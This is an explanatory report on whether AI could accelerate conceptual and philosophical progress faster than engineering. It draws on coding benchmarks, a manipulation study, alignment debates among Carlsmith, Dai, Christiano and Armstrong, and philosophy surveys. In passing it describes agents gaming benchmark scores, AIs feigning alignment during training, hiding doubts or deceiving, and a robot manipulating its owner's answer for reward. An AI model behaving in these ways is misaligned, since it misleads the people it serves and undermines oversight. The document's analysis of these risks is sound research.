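# Could AI speed up conceptual and philosophical progress faster than engineering?

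## What counts as conceptual progress, and what would "faster" mean?

Conceptual progress is progress on questions that people can only approach by weighing arguments, because no experiment, calculation or answer key would settle them. The best-known examples come from philosophy, such as whether humans have free will. Engineering progress is improvement in what people can build, and tests, benchmarks or everyday use show whether it has happened. AI systems already do much of the work of writing software. Whether they could speed up conceptual work as much or more matters especially to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend and behave safely. Much of alignment is engineering, but some of the questions behind it are conceptual.

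Making a program run faster is a task that a computer can mark. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, gave 16 AI coding agents (language models that can edit files and run commands) a set of 32 working programs, adapted from scientific applications and supercomputing competitions, with eight hours to speed up each one. One program simulates the flow of air around a wing section. A valid submission has to complete all 250 iterations of the simulation and write out five full snapshots of the flow. When the agent has finished, a separate checking program, hidden from the agent, rebuilds the code, runs it on inputs that include new ones, and computes a reward:

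$$r = C \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{T}{B}\right)$$

Here $B$ is the original running time, $T$ is the new one, and $C$ is 1 if the output passes every correctness check and 0 if it does not. A correct program scores 0.5 if it takes half the original time and 0.9 if it takes a tenth. A program with the wrong output scores 0, however fast it is. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 67.4% over the 32 tasks, and the other fifteen agents averaged between 25.5% and 59.4%.

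Some human judgement remains even here. People chose the original programs and decided how much numerical error to tolerate. Agents also sometimes find shortcuts that raise the score without really improving the program. In *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a similar test, an automated screen flags suspicious speed-ups and experts rule on the borderline cases. But the experts are answering a narrow question, and they can use hidden tests, measurement logs and the agent's code to answer it.

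Another kind of conceptual task is deciding what counts as manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had to choose a definition before they could measure anything in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with nine experiments and 10,101 participants. They define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person is free to examine. On this view, manipulation always wrongs its target, whether or not it works. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that exploits someone's fears without serious effect has therefore wronged that person by the researchers' standard, but may fall outside the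 ban.

The team then counted manipulative cues in the model's messages and measured how much participants' beliefs and behaviour shifted compared with those of people who had only read information cards. They called the shift "persuasive efficacy" and avoided "manipulative" because honest argument can also change minds. The number of cues did not consistently predict the size of the shift. More participants would make both measurements more precise but would not settle which of them, if either, measures manipulation.

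One could of course adopt a definition by decree and have a computer score against it. The score would then be only as good as the definition, and the definition was what people wanted to know. Nor does it always help to ask them. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, points out that direct brainwashing is an obvious case of manipulation while emotional rhetoric is not, and that a highly capable AI might foresee a person giving one verdict if it framed the question one way and the opposite verdict if it framed it another way. Choosing the framing would then raise the very issue on which the AI wanted advice. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, but writes these essays in a personal capacity.)

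### How models learn from a score

The contrast matters because of how developers train language models. A model first reads an enormous quantity of text and predicts each next word or word fragment. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its responses. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely.

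A reward is verifiable when an automatic check computes it. The check might run a program's tests, compare a final answer with the known one, or pass a proof to a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. These checks need no human grader, so a developer can run them on a vast number of attempts. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) observe in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer, have advanced quickly on tasks with this kind of feedback, such as coding and mathematics. A developer could also reward a model for its opinions about manipulation, but that reward would have to come from somebody's approval, and people can approve of a persuasive mistake.

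In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) find the same asymmetry between two branches of AI research. Researchers trying to make a model more capable can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Researchers trying to align a model want to know whether it will do something harmful and unintended in use, but they cannot safely release it to find out. They instead use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. The paper classes that judgement as a fuzzy task, one that has no clear criteria for success and on which competent experts may disagree.

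But "fuzzy" is broader than "conceptual". Bowkis and colleagues also count recognising objects in a picture as fuzzy, because it is hard to specify exactly what makes an answer right, even though almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus.

### Two definitions

Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if it meets two conditions. First, people have no realistic access to a ground truth (a known correct answer against which to score an output) and no widely accepted method for resolving the question. Second, people can make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. The second condition excludes questions like how many times Julius Caesar sneezed in 50 BC, because the answer can't be recovered and arguing about it doesn't bring anyone closer to it.

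Whether a question is conceptual doesn't depend on how hard it is. Cooper and colleagues list the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, among the non-conceptual questions. It remains unproven, but mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof. Whether a given chemical can cause cancer is also non-conceptual, because toxicologists know what sort of evidence would decide it. Many subjects include both kinds of question. Voting theory, for example, includes the mathematical question of whether a set of axioms is inconsistent and the conceptual question of which properties a voting rule ought to have.

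Cooper and colleagues assume that, on questions with no answer key, people can judge an argument more easily than a conclusion, particularly when they see the argument alongside existing ones. For example, few philosophers would claim to know whether utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, is true. But if someone defends it only for worlds with finite amounts of well-being, people on either side can see that the objection that it breaks down with infinite amounts is nearly irrelevant. They built a dataset of expert ratings on this assumption. They concede that they have little theoretical justification for it and point instead to experience. Few of the large philosophical debates have ever been resolved, yet both camps often agree on which arguments matter. If they are right, a debate can progress without being resolved, as people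 discard bad objections and find the considerations that matter most. This is a weaker kind of progress than finding an answer, and it may be too weak for some purposes.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts fields by how people can evaluate their research. In "number go up" fields, evaluators rely mostly on a clear metric, such as a language model's error when it predicts internet text. In normal science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was worth running and how to interpret it, but they can rely on experiments and on formal methods (the techniques of mathematics and logic). Carlsmith calls research conceptual when neither experiments nor formal methods help much. Evaluators then have to reach a view by thinking and arguing, and they get no later result that shows whether they were right.

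Einstein's theory of relativity does not count as conceptual research under this definition, because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions instead of relying on argument alone. This sounds odd, since the theory overturned the prevailing ideas of space and time, and Carlsmith calls it a giant conceptual breakthrough. Forecasting the distant future does count, because although a forecast for 2100 will turn out true or false, people who have to act on it today cannot wait to find out.

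Research can therefore change category as the available tests change. Some early ideas about AI systems that feign good behaviour during training were purely theoretical when first proposed, but researchers could test them experimentally once models were capable enough. An AI could help with a conceptual question by devising an experiment that turns it into a scientific one.

Philosophy is only part of conceptual research. Carlsmith uses "philosophy" to mean mainly the attempt to work out how human concepts apply to cases, including strange ones. For example, a philosopher proposes that knowledge is justified true belief, and someone else describes a person who reads the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true and the person has good grounds for it, but most people hesitate to call it knowledge, so either the definition or the intuition has to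 be revised. The aim is reflective equilibrium, a state in which judgements about cases and general principles have been adjusted until they fit together. Forecasting and much of the work of setting an overall strategy for AI safety are conceptual research but not philosophy in this sense. An AI might therefore do well at one kind of conceptual research and poorly at another.

### Does ordinary science depend on conceptual thinking?

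John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that normal science depends heavily on conceptual thinking. Wentworth wanted to know how long neurons take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, and found two conflicting figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. As far as he could tell, the shorter figure came from timing how fast the neurotransmitter clears the synaptic cleft, the narrow gap between two neurons. Treating that as the reabsorption time assumes that reabsorption is what clears the gap. Wentworth thinks this assumption is wrong and that the experimenters timed the neurotransmitter drifting away.

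He then imagined a scientist, Emma, who trusts only experiments and proofs. Emma suspects a faulty measurement, so she repeats both experiments. She gets the same two numbers and concludes that biology is messy and results depend on the method. She never considers that one experiment might not be measuring what its authors believed, because nobody had written that assumption down.

Carlsmith agreed that science is full of this kind of thinking, but replied that the definition concerns the tools for evaluating a claim once somebody has made it. For example, if an AI suggested that the 1-millisecond figure reflects diffusion, biologists could plausibly test that.

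Wentworth accepted the definition but did not find it reassuring. A reader can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper is missing a key idea, but has no way to confirm a claim that nothing is missing. Wentworth says that current models sometimes miss a confusion in an explanation he shows them. Carlsmith answered that engineering has the same problem. Someone who asks an AI for a more efficient model design can measure how efficient its design is, but cannot tell whether it overlooked a better one. Wentworth ended up roughly agreeing that alignment research has no special disadvantage in this respect. He added that if heavy reinforcement learning fails to make AI good at conceptual thinking, he would not expect it to make AI very good at normal science either.

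Carlsmith's line is more useful for a comparison with engineering because it identifies the work that cannot be scored automatically. The line is blurry, though. Another participant wanted to replace the categories with a spectrum from easy to hard to verify, and Carlsmith accepted that ease of verification is what matters in the end. Wentworth's example still matters to the comparison, because if engineers and scientists regularly need to notice bad assumptions, an AI that is poor at noticing them will hold back engineering too. That limits how far the two speeds can diverge.

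### Three meanings of "faster"

Output per year, the simplest meaning of "faster", is of little use here because we have no common unit for comparing a good objection to utilitarianism with a program that runs twice as fast. A language model can also write thousands of philosophical essays without making progress on any question.

Relative speed-up avoids the problem of units by comparing each field with itself. It is the rate of progress with AI divided by the rate people would have managed alone. If, for example, AI multiplied conceptual progress by 20 and engineering progress by 10, conceptual work would have sped up more, even if philosophers still settled far fewer questions per year than engineers solved problems. We would still need to estimate progress within each field, and for conceptual questions that estimate depends on judging arguments.

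An answer is timely if it arrives before people have to act on it. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the last chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, describes his view that a discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been. Getting an answer earlier is worth little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which later people or machines will probably be better equipped to answer anyway, but it can be worth a great deal for questions about AI safety. The rest of this report tests for relative speed-up and timeliness, not output per year.

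The two are connected, because engineering sets many of the deadlines. Suppose that people working without AI would need $W_c$ years to answer a conceptual question and $W_e$ years to build the technology that makes the answer urgent. If AI multiplies the two rates by constant factors $s_c$ and $s_e$, the answer comes after $W_c/s_c$ years and the technology after $W_e/s_e$. The answer is in time only if

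$$\frac{s_c}{s_e} > \frac{W_c}{W_e}.$$

If the thinking would take 40 years without AI and the building 20, AI would have to speed up the thinking more than twice as much as the building for the answer to come before the building is finished. If the thinking would take only 5 years, the answer would still come first even if AI sped up the building three times as much as the thinking.

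## Which questions behind AI alignment are conceptual, and can they wait?

A conceptual question can wait until people build something that depends on the answer. Alignment researchers disagree about how many can wait. Some think developers need philosophical answers, or at least a reliable way of reaching them, before they build very capable AI systems. Others expect rough answers to be good enough at first and would leave the harder thinking until AI can help with it.

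### The questions

Suppose an AI system advising a patient about an operation can say either that 90 of every 100 patients survive or that 10 of every 100 die. A doctor choosing between these sentences has only a rough idea of their effect. A system that could predict which sentence would lead this patient to agree would come close to making the decision for them by choosing its words. A rule against lying doesn't help, because both sentences are true. Giving both figures helps a little, but the system still has to choose an order, a tone and what else to mention. People have had little practice with this problem. Carlsmith expects highly capable AIs to predict and control their listeners' reactions far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers.

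Another group of questions concerns whose values an AI should follow and how it should extend them to new cases. Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values will disagree about this, but people who start from the same values may also disagree because they extend them differently, and perhaps no extension is correct. Such cases raise questions in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* examines one reason to doubt moral beliefs. If evolution gave people these beliefs because they helped their ancestors survive, people would probably hold them whether or not they were true. Dale and Saad argue that such doubts make it harder even to pose the alignment problem. They favour a "parliamentary" approach, which generally means giving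 several moral views a share of influence instead of relying on one.

Developers also have to consider which beings matter morally, and whether AI systems could be among them. The answer seems to depend on what consciousness is, and philosophers don't agree on a theory of it.

Decision theory studies what makes a choice rational. For example, two copies of one AI program might act for different owners and be unable to communicate. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Some decision theorists recommend defecting, since it earns more whatever the other copy does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects). Others recommend cooperating, since two copies of the same program will choose alike and so will earn either 3 each or 1 each. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether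 an agent should reason only from what its action causes, or also from what its action implies about the other copy. Carlsmith thinks AIs that approach decision theory wrongly could plausibly do catastrophic damage in conflicts and negotiations.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, thinks questions like these make a good outcome much harder to reach. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the premise that a good long-term future requires people or their AIs to get many philosophical questions right. The next premise is that people find these questions hard. Dai then lists the ways in which things could go well despite this, assuming that everything else about the AI works:

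1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it reaches its conclusions. They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI.
3. The AI learns to do philosophy from people, or consults simulations of people.
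4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress some time after AI arrives but before anyone colonises space, and people spend thousands or millions of years thinking, perhaps with AI's help.
5. AIs are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their users. Enough users care about philosophy, and their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of resources until they have worked out the answers. Nobody's ignorance causes a disaster in the meantime.

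The last premise is that each of these will probably go wrong somewhere. Companies and countries compete, coordinating is hard, and people's own values and judgement may fail in unfamiliar conditions. Dai concludes that developers have to hit a smaller target than they may think.

A commenter named Shmi called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that the list contained only the routes people had come up with so far, and that if every plausible approach looks difficult after a long search, the problem probably is difficult. Shmi accepted that this was some evidence, and recalled that physicists in the 1950s and 1960s failed to extend their successful methods to gravity and have made little progress since. But Shmi also noted that Soviet physicists rejected an approach to quantum theory for years because of a mathematical inconsistency. Physicists elsewhere worked around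 it, and the resulting theory of light and electrons became the most precise in physics, although by Shmi's account the inconsistency is still there. Alignment researchers might likewise get adequate results without settling the underlying philosophy.

How much the argument proves depends on what counts as a good future. Another commenter, William_S, distinguished a pretty good future, in which human descendants live happy lives, from the best achievable one. Dai was thinking of possibilities such as influencing universes much larger than ours, where a philosophical mistake could lose enormous value without making anyone's life worse. William_S was willing to accept the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but not as proof that a pretty good future requires much philosophical progress. Dai conceded a significant chance that people will get lucky and the philosophy will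 turn out not to be so hard, but did not want to rely on it.

By 2025 Dai had become more concerned with which problems would get attention in time. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. Dai argues that they are unlikely to release an AI system while a legible problem looks unsolved, but may well release one despite an illegible problem. Solving only the legible problems would therefore bring the release forward and leave less time for the illegible ones. Dai's list of neglected problems, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, opens with philosophy, including probability theory, decision theory and metaethics.

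One commenter doubted that leaders hold back even for problems they can see. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If the commenter is right, solving legible problems does less to hasten a release than Dai fears, but we also can't count on leaders to wait for philosophical progress.

Dai drew a more drastic conclusion in *Wei Dai's Shortform* in late 2025: without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades, people will probably fail to reduce at least one of these risks to an acceptable level. In June 2026, Fin Moorhouse interviewed Dai for the research organisation Forethought, and they discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs on crucial questions about the long-run future, whether AIs' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics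 and science, and whether good institutions could be enough without philosophical agreement.

### The case for waiting

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had answered Dai more than two years before the 2019 post, in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). Christiano rejected an earlier argument that developers would have to settle a wide range of philosophical questions before building AI because building it would lock in the answers. He accepted that philosophical ignorance does some harm, for example when people weigh haste against the risk of extinction or try to bargain effectively, but he tentatively expected the total harm from philosophical error to be "modest over the next subjective century". He was more confident that controlling AI and understanding philosophy are separate problems, and that the difficulty of one is no reason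 to give up on the other.

A subjective century is a hundred years' worth of thinking, which AIs could do in one year if they thought a hundred times as fast as people. Christiano's estimate therefore implies less calendar time than it seems to, and the delay is useful only if some of that thinking goes into philosophy.

Carlsmith's case for waiting is that AI systems don't need exactly the right values for what they have to do in the near future. An AI built to rule the universe well forever would need values that are exactly right, including those it would reach after long reflection. Carlsmith would rather build AIs that follow instructions, don't go rogue, and strengthen the institutions people already use to deal with hard questions. People would have to handle the next few steps well without knowing everything that comes after, as they always have.

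Going rogue is also fairly easy to recognise. Nobody needs a theory of ethics to see that an AI should not kill people, copy itself out of its developer's control or lie about its motives. When a well-behaved AI faces a subtler question, it can often ask people. It may still get some answers wrong, and the mistakes may be serious, but people often make philosophical mistakes, from whether a remark was dishonest to whether a fetus is a person, and society continues to function. Carlsmith reserves "existential" for errors that put civilisation permanently on the wrong path.

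Borderline cases may matter less than they seem to. Someone who values life might wonder whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive. There may be no answer, and even if the pattern counts as alive, the features that make it a borderline case may also make it less valuable.

Earlier writers on alignment worried that a powerful AI would seek out such cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, argued that people could not even build a machine that maximises paperclips in the ordinary sense, because it would end up making odd objects that it counted as paperclips but people did not. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand the pressure that a particular AI puts on it. An AI that treats honesty as a limit on its behaviour is not looking for the most honest act possible, so it has less reason to drift towards strange cases.

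Even a rule that is easy to state can fail if an AI concludes that the rule is wrong. Carlsmith notes that an AI might start out committed to honesty, decide on reflection that this commitment was misguided, and begin to deceive people. An AI needs little philosophy to recognise a lie, but whether lying is wrong is a philosophical question, and the AI's answer may affect what it does.

Waiting also assumes that AI will be able to help later. Rohin Shah, summarising Dai's 2019 post for a newsletter, was most optimistic about corrigible AI, meaning AI that people can correct. He thought people and such AIs could work on philosophy together if enough of those in charge cared about it. Dai objected that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, AI probably won't be able to help much either. Shah replied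 that if AI can't help because metaphilosophy is simply too hard, that is no argument for working on it now, and he saw no reason to believe that AI would be unable to help because people had neglected the subject beforehand. He admitted he had no good arguments for his optimism and took it out of the newsletter, but he remained optimistic.

In a later post, *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai gives another reason to doubt that aligned AIs will make good philosophers. Dai argues that since nobody has solved metaethics, a competent thinker should be unsure about the nature of values. But an AI that is unsure about this cannot be certain that it ought to serve human wishes. If there are objective moral truths, for example, they may sometimes conflict with what people want. Training that rewards firm loyalty could therefore suppress honest thinking about ethics,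 or teach the AI to hide its doubts. A commenter suggested dividing the work among systems that do philosophical research without acting on it, systems that plan on behalf of people, and simple tools that follow instructions, but was unsure whether this would remove the conflict.

### Why an AI may be unable to ask

Manipulation is the hardest case for anyone who wants to leave the conceptual questions for later, and Carlsmith treats it as an exception. He thinks systematic manipulation of people by AIs could itself be an existential catastrophe. A well-meaning AI would want to avoid manipulating people, and if it were unsure whether something was manipulative, it would naturally ask the people involved.

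Armstrong described a simpler case in which asking goes wrong. A robot has to deliver a parcel and doesn't know whether its owner wants it at home or at the office. Its programmers tell it to maximise

$$w = I_u u + I_v v, \qquad I_u + I_v = 1.$$

Here $u$ scores the robot as if the owner wanted home delivery, and $v$ as if the owner wanted office delivery. The switch $I_u$ is 1 if the owner, when asked, says "home", and $I_v$ is 1 if the owner says "office". Suppose a correct delivery earns 10 points and a wrong one earns none, and the robot loses 1 point for the energy used on the trip home or 4 for the trip to the office. If the owner is equally likely to give either answer, a robot that asks neutrally and does as it is told averages $(9+6)/2 = 7.5$. A robot that can get the owner to say "home" can score 9 every time, so it has a reason to influence the answer.

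Christiano thought the trouble lay in an odd choice of goal. The programmers could instead treat the owner's preference as a fact that was fixed before the robot did anything, and the answer as evidence about it. Let $H$ mean that the owner wants home delivery. Then for any way of asking, $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(H \mid \text{answer}, q)\right] = P(H).$$

The robot cannot expect any wording of the question to make it more confident, on average, that the owner wants home delivery. If it knows that it forced the answer "home", it learns nothing from the answer and is still only 50% sure. Going home then earns an average of $0.5 \times 10 - 1 = 4$. A neutral question that the owner answers accurately still earns 7.5, so the robot now does better by asking fairly.

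Armstrong replied that a robot with a bad model of people could do much the same harm. If it assumes that people are always rational, and someone at gunpoint reports being blissfully happy, it will conclude that this person enjoys being threatened. A better model would avoid that mistake. But Christiano's remedy also works only if the person already has a preference before the robot speaks. The owner of a parcel presumably does. But if an AI asks someone whether a certain emotional appeal is manipulative, that person may have no view until they hear the case described. If the way it is described determines their answer, there is no earlier preference for the AI to discover.

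The AI could describe the case in two opposing ways. That would often help, but an AI that could predict the effects of thousands of descriptions would still have to choose which two to show, and in which order. Alternatively, people could say in advance how they want an AI to consult them. Christiano understood the computer scientist Stuart Russell to hold a similar view, that people have preferences about how to deliberate on moral questions, and that an AI should learn those preferences and then carry out the deliberation. Such instructions could, for example, rule out appeals to fear. But they would probably also include words such as "balanced" and "misleading", which the AI would have to apply to situations that nobody had foreseen.

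Sometimes the AI will not be able to consult anyone. Carlsmith imagines a superintelligence wondering whether an interaction involving a million bots counts as manipulation, when the interaction is too elaborate for any human to understand a description of it. In other cases there may be no time to ask.

Shah and Dai had discussed the related danger that an AI's questions might corrupt the values of the people answering them. Shah suggested that the AI could help develop a theory of how values become corrupted, and hold back its risky questions until the theory was ready. Dai had already pointed out that in a fast-moving world a corrigible AI might need to ask about many things. Competition makes waiting even harder, because a company whose AI keeps postponing decisions may lose customers to one whose AI does not.

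None of this shows that an AI needs a complete theory of manipulation. Carlsmith thinks an AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty could still behave honestly in the cases that matter, just as two people with different ideas of honesty can both be honest. But borderline cases require a closer match to the human concept, and an AI that talks to people all day will face many of them.

### Which questions come first

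Questions about manipulation and honesty arise while people are still building AI. Carlsmith would build AIs that don't go rogue and then use them to work on harder questions, but most of the advanced AIs used for that work would already be able to manipulate people. Postponing any other question also depends on avoiding manipulation, because people expect to judge the question sensibly later, and they won't if AI has manipulated them in the meantime.

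Developers also need an early answer to whose values an AI should follow, since they have to train it to behave in some way. A provisional answer may be enough if people can revise it. Dai disputes this because training could weaken the reasoning that would expose a mistake, and because people may have no fair way to revise the answer. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai pointed out that human philosophical traditions contradict one another. Developers therefore seem to face a choice between imposing their own tradition on everyone else and having AI reproduce all of them, and Dai finds neither acceptable.

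It is less clear whether the moral status of AI can wait. Carlsmith lists consciousness and which beings matter among the questions that a good future must get right but that people need not settle now. People could keep control of AI without a theory of consciousness. But if some AI systems can suffer, they will suffer during the delay, and a better theory later will not undo that suffering. Dai therefore counts AI welfare among the problems that may require a pause of decades.

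Decision theory could probably wait until AIs make threats or binding agreements on people's behalf, though that may happen soon. In 2016 Christiano listed bargaining among the areas where ignorance does harm, but he expected the total harm to be modest. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled*, an essay on preparing for advanced AI, is more cautious and argues that developers should improve AIs' reasoning about decision theory and other high-stakes philosophical topics. It favours preparing AIs broadly for such topics, though it rates this as the technically hardest method. Steering them towards particular conclusions might be a last resort.

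The best questions to postpone are how to settle space and how to govern a world with superintelligent AI, provided that nobody does anything irreversible first. Carlsmith would leave such questions until AI can help. Dai expects people to need at least a century of reflection, and objects that without understanding metaphilosophy they could not tell whether AI was helping them think or misleading them. Dai adds that if AIs turned out to surpass people at most things but not at philosophy, it would probably be too late to stop. Dai sees only one slim chance of avoiding this, which is that the AIs themselves might recognise that they were bad at philosophy and understand why that called for a pause.

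## How much progress has philosophy made without AI?

Philosophy's progress without AI is the baseline for measuring any speed-up, and the reasons it has been slow suggest which obstacles AI could remove. When David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers in a 2020 survey whether there is any philosophical progress, 42% answered "a lot", 47% "a little" and 4% "none". Much of the dispute is about what would count as progress.

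### Convergence on the big questions

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers takes it as obvious that philosophy has made some progress and asks why it hasn't made more. He argues that philosophers have converged less on the truth about the big questions of their field than mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists have on theirs. The big questions in philosophy include how the mind relates to the body, whether people have free will and what the basic principles of morality are.

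Convergence here means a rise in agreement, over some period, on whichever answer is most popular at the end of it. The questions have to be ones that seemed big at the start of the period, because people tend to stop calling a question big once they agree on it. Chalmers leaves open how to measure agreement but suggests a version of a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

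Here $D_o$ is how often pairs of respondents disagree and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree by chance. Suppose a question has two possible answers and people answering by chance would pick each half the time, so that $D_e = 0.5$. If 60% of people choose one answer, two people picked at random disagree $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$ of the time, and alpha is only 0.04. It rises to 0.36 if 80% choose the same answer and to 0.81 if 95% do.

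The argument has two premises:

1. Philosophers have not converged on answers to the big questions as much as scientists have.
2. If they have not converged that much on answers, they have not converged that much on the truth.

The second premise could fail if scientists had mostly converged on errors while philosophers slowly moved towards the truth. Scientific theories often turn out to be false in detail, but Chalmers replies that we can ask about broad alternatives instead. Physicists have replaced Niels Bohr's model of the atom, for example, but they were right to agree that atoms exist. The premise requires only that agreement in science be at least as good a guide to truth as agreement in philosophy.

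The first premise is harder to test, because nobody surveyed philosophers in 1809 or 1909. Chalmers compares two lists from the early twentieth century. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert posed 23 problems, and by Chalmers's count mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven more. Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* appeared in 1912, and none of its problems has an answer that all philosophers accept. The gap is large, although the comparison is a little unfair to philosophy. Hilbert was choosing research targets, while Russell was introducing beginners to questions that had already gone unanswered for centuries.

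### What the surveys found

In November 2009 Bourget and Chalmers ran a survey through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy research. They invited about 2,000 members of 99 leading philosophy departments to answer 30 multiple-choice questions, and 931 did. More than 80% of them agreed on only one question, answering that there is an external world and that people can know about it. On 23 of the 30 questions, fewer than 60% chose the most popular answer.

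For the larger 2020 survey, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) invited 7,685 philosophers around the world and received 1,785 completed surveys, a response rate of 23%. Everyone answered 40 main questions and at least ten of another 60. Among the main questions, the one about the external world again produced the widest agreement, at 80%. Next was the experience machine, a hypothetical device that would give its user a pleasant simulated life; 77% would refuse to enter it. Some of the other 60 questions produced more agreement. For example, 82% thought that abortion in the first three months of pregnancy is permissible.

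33% of respondents said the meaning of life is subjective, 32% said it is objective and 16% said there is none. Philosophers were also divided on several questions that matter to alignment. In ethics, 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% deontology, which starts from duties, and 31% consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Respondents could choose more than one. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, raises the same issue as the two copies of an AI program that must each decide whether to cooperate. In Newcomb's problem, 39% chose the option supported by considering only what an action causes, and 31% chose the other.

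To see how views had changed, Bourget and Chalmers compared the 2009 answers with the 2020 answers of 648 philosophers at similar departments. For each view, they calculated a "swing", the change in its lead over the average of the available answers. This partly corrects for the 2020 form making it easier to choose several answers. Chalmers had named the eight questions below as big questions of the past.

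| Question | Leading answer | 2009 | 2020 | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External world | It exists and people can know about it | 81.6% | 83.2% | +1.3 |
| God | Atheism | 72.8% | 74.2% | +1.8 |
| Free will | It is compatible with determinism | 59.1% | 62.8% | +3.5 |
| Mind | It is physical | 56.5% | 57.4% | +1.1 |
| Metaethics | Moral realism (there are moral facts) | 56.4% | 59.9% | +2.7 |
| Metaphilosophy | Naturalism (philosophy is close to science) | 49.8% | 43.2% | −1.7 |
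| Knowledge | Empiricism (it comes from experience) | 35.0% | 33.0% | −1.4 |
| Ethics | Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | −1.5 |

The leading answer gained ground on five questions and lost ground on three, for an average gain of about 0.7 points over eleven years. That is a short time in philosophy, and because the response rate in the surveyed departments fell from 47% to 27%, small changes may reflect who replied. Still, the results show no sign of the kind of convergence that mathematicians have reached on Hilbert's problems.

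Individual philosophers seldom changed their minds. Among people who answered both surveys, most swings were under two points. Views that gained more support across departments than within this group were often ones younger philosophers favoured, so some of the change came from new philosophers joining.

Agreement among philosophers also depends on which philosophers are asked, and sometimes on the order of the questions. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78% favoured theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. 89% of philosophers would divert it if they saw this case before a similar one about pushing a man off a footbridge, but only 78% would if they saw it afterwards. Bourget and Chalmers found that order effects this strong were unusual.

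### No progress, or more than people notice?

Eric Dietrich thinks philosophy has not advanced at all. In *There Is No Progress in Philosophy* (2011), he imagines Aristotle arriving on a modern campus. In physics, Aristotle learns that a feather and an iron ball fall at the same rate in a vacuum. In biology, he hears about genetics and evolution. He is so shocked that he faints. But in a metaphysics class, he knows exactly what the professor is talking about and raises his hand to point out some errors.

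As evidence of progress, philosophers often say that they have concepts Aristotle lacked and that they now know slavery is wrong. Dietrich responds that the new concepts were supposed to produce agreed theories, and asks where those theories are. He credits activists and political leaders with changing people's minds about slavery, and says philosophers still cannot agree on why it is wrong.

The story would go differently in a logic class, where Aristotle would find that his system covers only a small part of the subject. Modern logic gave people ways to settle questions about valid argument that they could not settle before, though Dietrich treats it as a change of style. One might reply that logic has become a separate discipline. But a common explanation for philosophy's poor record is that people stop calling a problem philosophical once they have a good method for solving it. Physics,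 psychology, linguistics and economics grew out of philosophy, and Alan Turing's analysis of computation helped found computer science.

Chalmers accepts much of this but doubts it changes the comparison. He thinks these disciplines have resolved only a small fraction of the questions that philosophers considered big in 1809. Psychology has not settled how the mind relates to the body, and linguistics has not settled the deepest questions about meaning.

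Daniel Stoljar defends a "reasonable optimism", on which philosophers have solved many big problems but overlook this because a new problem inherits the old one's name. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *Thinking about Progress*, describe one of Stoljar's examples, which comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. The following three claims cannot all be true:

- There are facts about meaning.
- If there are facts about meaning, facts about behaviour fix all of them.
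- If there are facts about meaning, facts about behaviour do not fix all of them.

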